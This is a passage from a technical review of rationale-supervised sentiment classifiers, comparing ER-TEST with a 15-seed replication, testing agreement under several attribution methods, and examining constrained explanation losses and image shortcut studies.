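
The table compares the two studies' results for supervised attention. The ER-TEST scores are accuracies and the others are macro F1, all in percent.

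| Test reviews | ER-TEST: labels only | ER-TEST: highlights | Change | 15 seeds: labels only | 15 seeds: highlights | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 94.22 | 93.89 | −0.33 | 94.36 | 94.33 | −0.03 |
| Yelp | 92.07 | 94.75 | +2.68 | 94.41 | 95.09 | +0.68 |
| IMDb | 88.39 | 91.46 | +3.07 | 91.20 | 91.87 | +0.67 |
| Movies | 89.83 | 96.17 | +6.34 | 91.01 | 93.10 | +2.09 |
| Amazon | 90.72 | 92.18 | +1.46 | 83.89 | 84.10 | +0.21 |

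On Yelp and IMDb, the gain shrank because the ordinary model did better than in ER-TEST. Its Yelp score was 2.3 points higher, while the supervised model's was only 0.3 points higher. On Movies, the gain shrank mostly because the supervised model scored 3.1 points lower than in ER-TEST.

The number of seeds is not the only difference between the two experiments:

| | ER-TEST | Ferreira and colleagues |
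|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00002 for every model | chosen for each method from three values |
| Weight λ | 1 | 1, chosen from 0.6, 1 and 1.4 |
| IMDb reviews | the 488 originals of the contrast sets | a sample of 5,000 |
| Amazon reviews | products | films and television, from a newer collection |
| Longest text | 4,096 tokens | 1,024 tokens |

The change from accuracy to macro F1 matters little on Yelp and IMDb, where about half the reviews are positive. The Amazon scores are not comparable, because the reviews differ and 77.5% of the newer ones are positive. The learning rate could matter more, because Ferreira and colleagues ended up with a higher rate for the ordinary model than for the one with supervised attention. The single rate in ER-TEST may therefore have put the ordinary model at a disadvantage.

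Chance alone could also explain the smaller gains. On Yelp, the three ordinary runs in ER-TEST had a standard deviation of 2.66 points, so the 2.68-point gain has a standard error of about 1.5. The two studies' Yelp gains differ by 2.0 points, or about 1.3 standard errors. The newer result is therefore consistent with the older one, but much more precise.

With 15 seeds, the standard error on Yelp falls to 0.28 points, and the 0.68-point gain is 2.4 times that. The gains on Movies, IMDb and Amazon are 1.6, 1.3 and 0.8 times their standard errors. Only the Yelp gain would pass a two-sided test at the 5% level, and it would no longer pass after a correction for testing four datasets. All four gains are positive, but the same 15 models produced them, so they are not independent confirmations.

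### Fewer runs that generalise badly

Ferreira and colleagues plotted the score of every run and saw that some poor runs pulled down the ordinary model's average. They suggest that rationale supervision helps partly by making training less likely to produce a model that generalises badly. The standard deviations fit this account. With supervised attention, they fell from 0.99 to 0.44 on Yelp, from 1.63 to 1.10 on IMDb and from 4.38 to 2.44 on Movies.

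The standard deviations also limit how much a few poor runs can explain. If *n* runs have a standard deviation of *s*, and *k* of them score *d* points below the others on average, then

*d* ≤ √((*n* − 1) × *n* × *s*² / (*k* × (*n* − *k*))).

Suppose 3 of the 15 ordinary runs were poor. On Yelp, *d* could be at most 2.4 points, so these three runs could lower the average by at most 2.4 × 3/15, or 0.48 points. That is less than the gain of 0.68, so supervision must have helped more than three runs. On IMDb and Movies, the same calculation gives maximums of 0.79 and 2.12 points, so three poor runs could account for the whole gain on each dataset.

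Preventing poor runs would be useful because they are hard to spot in advance. Neither F1 nor agreement with the highlights on SST validation data predicted which models would do well on Movies, so someone with only SST data could not train several ordinary models and know which to discard. McCoy and colleagues had the same difficulty with HANS, where models with almost equal MNLI accuracy scored very differently.

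None of this shows that the highlighted words prevent the poor runs. Ferreira and colleagues did not train models on random highlights, so the penalty itself may have an effect. The choice of which version of each model to keep could also contribute. In both studies, the researchers kept the version with the lowest validation loss, which includes the explanation loss for supervised models, so supervision affects this choice as well as the training itself.

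### Checking the model with other attribution methods

If supervision makes a model rely more on the highlighted words, attribution methods other than the guided one should also give those words higher scores. Ferreira and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that a highlighted token scores higher than an unmarked one. Ties count as half, and chance is 50%.

In "Spielberg made a great film", with "great" and "film" highlighted, the two highlighted and three unmarked words form six pairs. With the invented attention weights from before training, "great" (0.20) has a higher weight than "made" and "a" but a lower one than "Spielberg" (0.50). "Film" (0.10) ties with "made" and "a" and has a lower weight than "Spielberg". Each tie counts as half, so the total is 2 + 1 = 3 out of 6, or an AUC of 50%. After training, both highlighted words have higher weights than all three others,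 and the AUC is 100%.

The researchers compared last-layer attention with input times gradient and three other methods:

| Method | How it scores an input token |
|---|---|
| Attention rollout | combines the attention weights of all layers to estimate how much of the token reaches the final vector |

| ALTI | measures how much each vector contributes to a layer's output, taking its size into account, and combines the layers |
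| DecompX | splits every internal vector into one part per input token and follows the parts through the network |

They used DecompX in two versions, one that stops at the final vector and one that continues to the label's score.

Rollout can detect some of the copying that last-layer attention misses. Suppose the last layer gives the position of "film" a weight of 0.40, and that position gave 0.90 of its attention to "Spielberg" in the layer below. This path alone adds 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 to the rollout score for "Spielberg", even if its last-layer attention is only 0.10. But rollout ignores the size of the vectors, which ALTI and DecompX take into account.

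The next table shows AUC on SST validation data, in percent, after training with the usual sum of task loss and explanation loss.

| Checked with | Labels only | Attention supervised | Rollout supervised | Input times gradient supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 37.0 | 44.6 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 28.7 | 27.6 |
| Input times gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 50.8 | 53.8 |
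| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| DecompX, final vector | 57.5 | 57.8 | 57.4 | 57.6 |
| DecompX, label score | 58.5 | 58.4 | 58.6 | 58.0 |

Supervising attention raised the agreement of last-layer attention by 43 points, but agreement hardly changed for rollout, input times gradient or either version of DecompX. When the researchers looked at each layer separately, agreement had risen only in the last one. They conclude that the model can "hack" the explanation loss by changing its last layer while using much the same words as before.

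The AUC could stay the same even if a model came to rely on different unmarked words. Ferreira and colleagues therefore also compared how each method ranked the tokens in different models. For the methods not used in training, the rankings from a supervised model and an ordinary model were mostly about as similar as those from two ordinary models.

ALTI is the exception. Its rise from 59.0% to 64.5% is almost six times its standard error and so unlikely to be chance. But the change was much smaller on 50 Yelp reviews, where ALTI's AUC went from 66.2% to 67.4%. (A language model, Llama 3 8B, highlighted these reviews, and the researchers corrected its highlights.) A higher ALTI score may also be weak evidence of how the model reaches its prediction. One model trained only on the attention loss, not on the labels, reached 78.2% with ALTI but 52.0% with the version of DecompX that continues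 to the label's score.

The results for supervised rollout give another reason to doubt that the gains come from the highlighted words. Agreement with the highlights barely changed under any method, including rollout itself, yet the average F1 rose by 0.68 points on IMDb and 1.71 on Movies. The IMDb gain was as large as the one from supervised attention. If these gains are real, something other than a closer match to the highlights produced them. But each gain is less than 1.5 standard errors, and the rollout models trained for at most 15 passes through the data, compared with 25 for the ordinary models.

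### Constrained rationale supervision

With the usual sum of two losses, a model can accept a high explanation loss in exchange for a low task loss. This happened with supervised rollout, where the explanation loss ended at 0.064 although 0.032 was achievable. Ferreira and colleagues therefore turned the explanation loss into a requirement:

minimise task loss(θ) subject to explanation loss(θ) ≤ *b*,

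where θ stands for the model's parameters. To choose the bound *b*, they first trained models on the explanation loss alone and noted how low it could go. For rollout, this gave a bound of 0.031 on the validation data.

They solved the problem by Lagrangian relaxation. In its standard form, this method minimises

task loss + μ × (explanation loss − *b*)

and adjusts μ during training. As long as the explanation loss is above *b*, μ rises and the penalty becomes heavier. When the loss is below *b*, μ falls, but never below zero. It works like a λ that grows until the model meets the requirement. From each run, the researchers kept the version with the lowest task loss among those whose explanation loss was less than 10% above *b*. None of the models trained with the usual sum came that close.

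The table shows AUC on SST validation data and F1 on the test sets, in percent.

| Training | AUC: ALTI | AUC: DecompX, label score | F1: SST | F1: Yelp | F1: IMDb | F1: Movies | F1: Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 59.0 | 58.5 | 94.36 | 94.41 | 91.20 | 91.01 | 83.89 |
| Constrained attention | 68.3 | 57.6 | 94.45 | 94.52 | 90.65 | 90.59 | 83.38 |
| Constrained rollout | 87.9 | 76.9 | 91.11 | 92.40 | 89.19 | 89.56 | 81.44 |
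| Constrained input times gradient | 74.8 | 61.3 | 91.59 | 88.99 | 83.35 | 75.80 | 79.95 |

With constrained attention, last-layer attention matched the highlights more closely than before, with an AUC of 87.6%, but the gains on unfamiliar reviews almost disappeared. If the match had caused the gains, a closer match should have preserved them.

Constrained rollout raised agreement under every method. Agreement rose from 50.7% to 67.6% under input times gradient, and from 57.5% to 81.3% under DecompX up to the final vector. But F1 fell by 2.0 points on both Yelp and IMDb, about six and four standard errors respectively. Constraining input times gradient was unstable. Only about a third of the runs lowered both losses, and even among the 15 runs that the researchers reported, F1 on Movies had a standard deviation of 15 points.

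Ferreira and colleagues explain why a loss on rollout is harder to satisfy superficially. A layer's rollout scores are calculated from its own attention weights and the scores of the layer below, so the loss acts directly on the attention weights in every layer. A loss on last-layer attention affects lower layers only through the vectors they pass up, so it doesn't necessarily stop them from copying information between words.

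#### Does relying on the highlights harm robustness?

The researchers conclude that stronger reliance on highlighted words doesn't seem to cause the gains on unfamiliar reviews. That conclusion is reasonable, but the results do not show that such reliance makes models less robust. Constrained rollout did the most damage on SST itself, where F1 fell by 3.3 points and its shortfall from 100% grew by 58%. The shortfall grew by 36% on Yelp, 23% on IMDb, 16% on Movies and 15% on Amazon. The model had become worse at judging sentiment in general. It might even have transferred better than an ordinary model that did equally poorly on SST.

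The model's new attributions also transferred only partly. With the version of DecompX that continues to the label's score, constrained rollout raised AUC by 18 points on SST but only 6 on the 50 Yelp reviews. The Yelp scores are therefore weaker evidence of what would happen if a model relied strongly on the right words in unfamiliar reviews.

Part of the problem may be that the target gives every highlighted word an equal share, although Joshi and colleagues point out that highlighted words are unlikely to be equally important. In an SST example from Kamp and colleagues, the highlighted words are "the greatest family-oriented", so the target would give "the" as much weight as "greatest". SST's rationales come from a rule applied to people's sentiment ratings of phrases, so nobody marked "the" as a reason by hand. A constraint based on the more lenient order loss would be a fairer test.

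Ferreira and colleagues offer two explanations. Human rationales may miss words that help a model, and the explanation loss may force the network to compute its answer in an unsuitable way. They found the same trade-off when they returned to the ordinary sum and raised λ from 0 to 100. With both attention and rollout, the task loss rose as the explanation loss fell, though it rose less with attention.

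The trade-off also appears outside sentiment, on e-SNLI. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini varied the share of training examples with human highlights from 0.1% to 100%, and their REFER system performed worse on the task as the share grew. The words it selected matched the human highlights about as well when half of the examples had highlights as when all of them did.

### What the attribution checks can miss

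AUC depends only on how the tokens rank, so it can miss a real change in reliance. In the linear example, doubling the weight of sentiment corrected the prediction for "A so-so film!", but AUC would stay the same if sentiment words already ranked above the punctuation. A rationale-supervised model could therefore respond better to edits without any improvement in AUC. In the experiment with planted punctuation, SHAP also failed to detect what BERT had learned from human highlights.

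A high AUC can be equally misleading. Ferreira and colleagues trained one set of models only to make their rollout scores match the highlights. These models never learned which label goes with which text. Yet when DecompX was applied up to the label's score, their AUC against the highlights was 77.1%, slightly higher than for the constrained models that did learn to classify. The output of the models trained only on highlights may well depend on the highlighted words, but they haven't learned whether "great" should make a review positive or negative.

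Attributions can also change for reasons that have little to do with the evidence a model has learned to use. *How to Probe* (2025) reports that attributions in image models depend strongly on how researchers trained the classification layer, which contains less than 10% of the parameters. Comparisons between models trained with different objectives therefore need caution, although this effect cannot easily explain why most of Ferreira and colleagues' measurements did not change.

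Their study covers one pretrained model and one task, and its test sets contain only unedited reviews. It therefore does not show whether supervised attention improves contrast consistency, as it appeared to in ER-TEST, or whether constrained rollout would do so despite its lower F1. Kamp and colleagues cite the study as a case where rationales do not necessarily improve out-of-domain classification, although the usual objective raised the averages slightly.

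Researchers have continued to supervise attention directly. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) trains attention with a squared-error loss on posts that people labelled offensive or hateful, and describes the resulting explanations as plausible and faithful. Given Ferreira and colleagues' results, a claim of faithfulness needs evidence beyond the supervised attention weights.

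### Attribution checks and edited inputs on the same models

Researchers have combined the two kinds of test more fully on images. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons? Evaluating Plausibility and Behavioral Change in Explanation-Guided Learning*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and planted one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, the type of background or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the clothing label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In one test set, it carried no information about the label.

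They used the outline of the clothing as the human rationale and compared two ways of training on it:

| Training | Largest average gain in accuracy without the shortcut | Effect on explanations or reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Losses on the attribution | 1.6 points | up to 14 points more attribution on the clothing |
| Edited training images that use the outline | 4.8 points | more reliance on the clothing |

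The most successful edit masked everything except the clothing. It worked best against the square and the background, which the mask removes, and less well against the tint, which also covers the clothing. None of the methods helped noticeably when the training images contained no shortcut.

To measure reliance, Dembinsky and colleagues tested each model on images that contained only the clothing and on images that contained only the shortcut, then subtracted the second accuracy from the first. For example, a model that gets 80% right from the clothing and 30% from the shortcut has a preference of 50 points for the clothing. The test is weakened by its masked images, which look unlike ordinary ones.

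The accuracy gains are probably somewhat overstated. For each method, the researchers chose the λ that gave the highest accuracy on the test set where the shortcut does not work. The ordinary model has no λ, so it did not get this advantage. Even with it, the attribution losses improved accuracy only slightly, so their effect on the heatmaps was a poor guide to their effect on accuracy.

Training with an attribution loss can also change the results of other attribution methods. In *Where Not to Learn* (2026), also on images, training on object outlines improved agreement with those outlines under methods that the training objective had not used. One of them, RISE, scores parts of an image by hiding them and observing how the prediction changes. However, the paper cautions that agreement with the outlines "alone still does not prove causal reliance".
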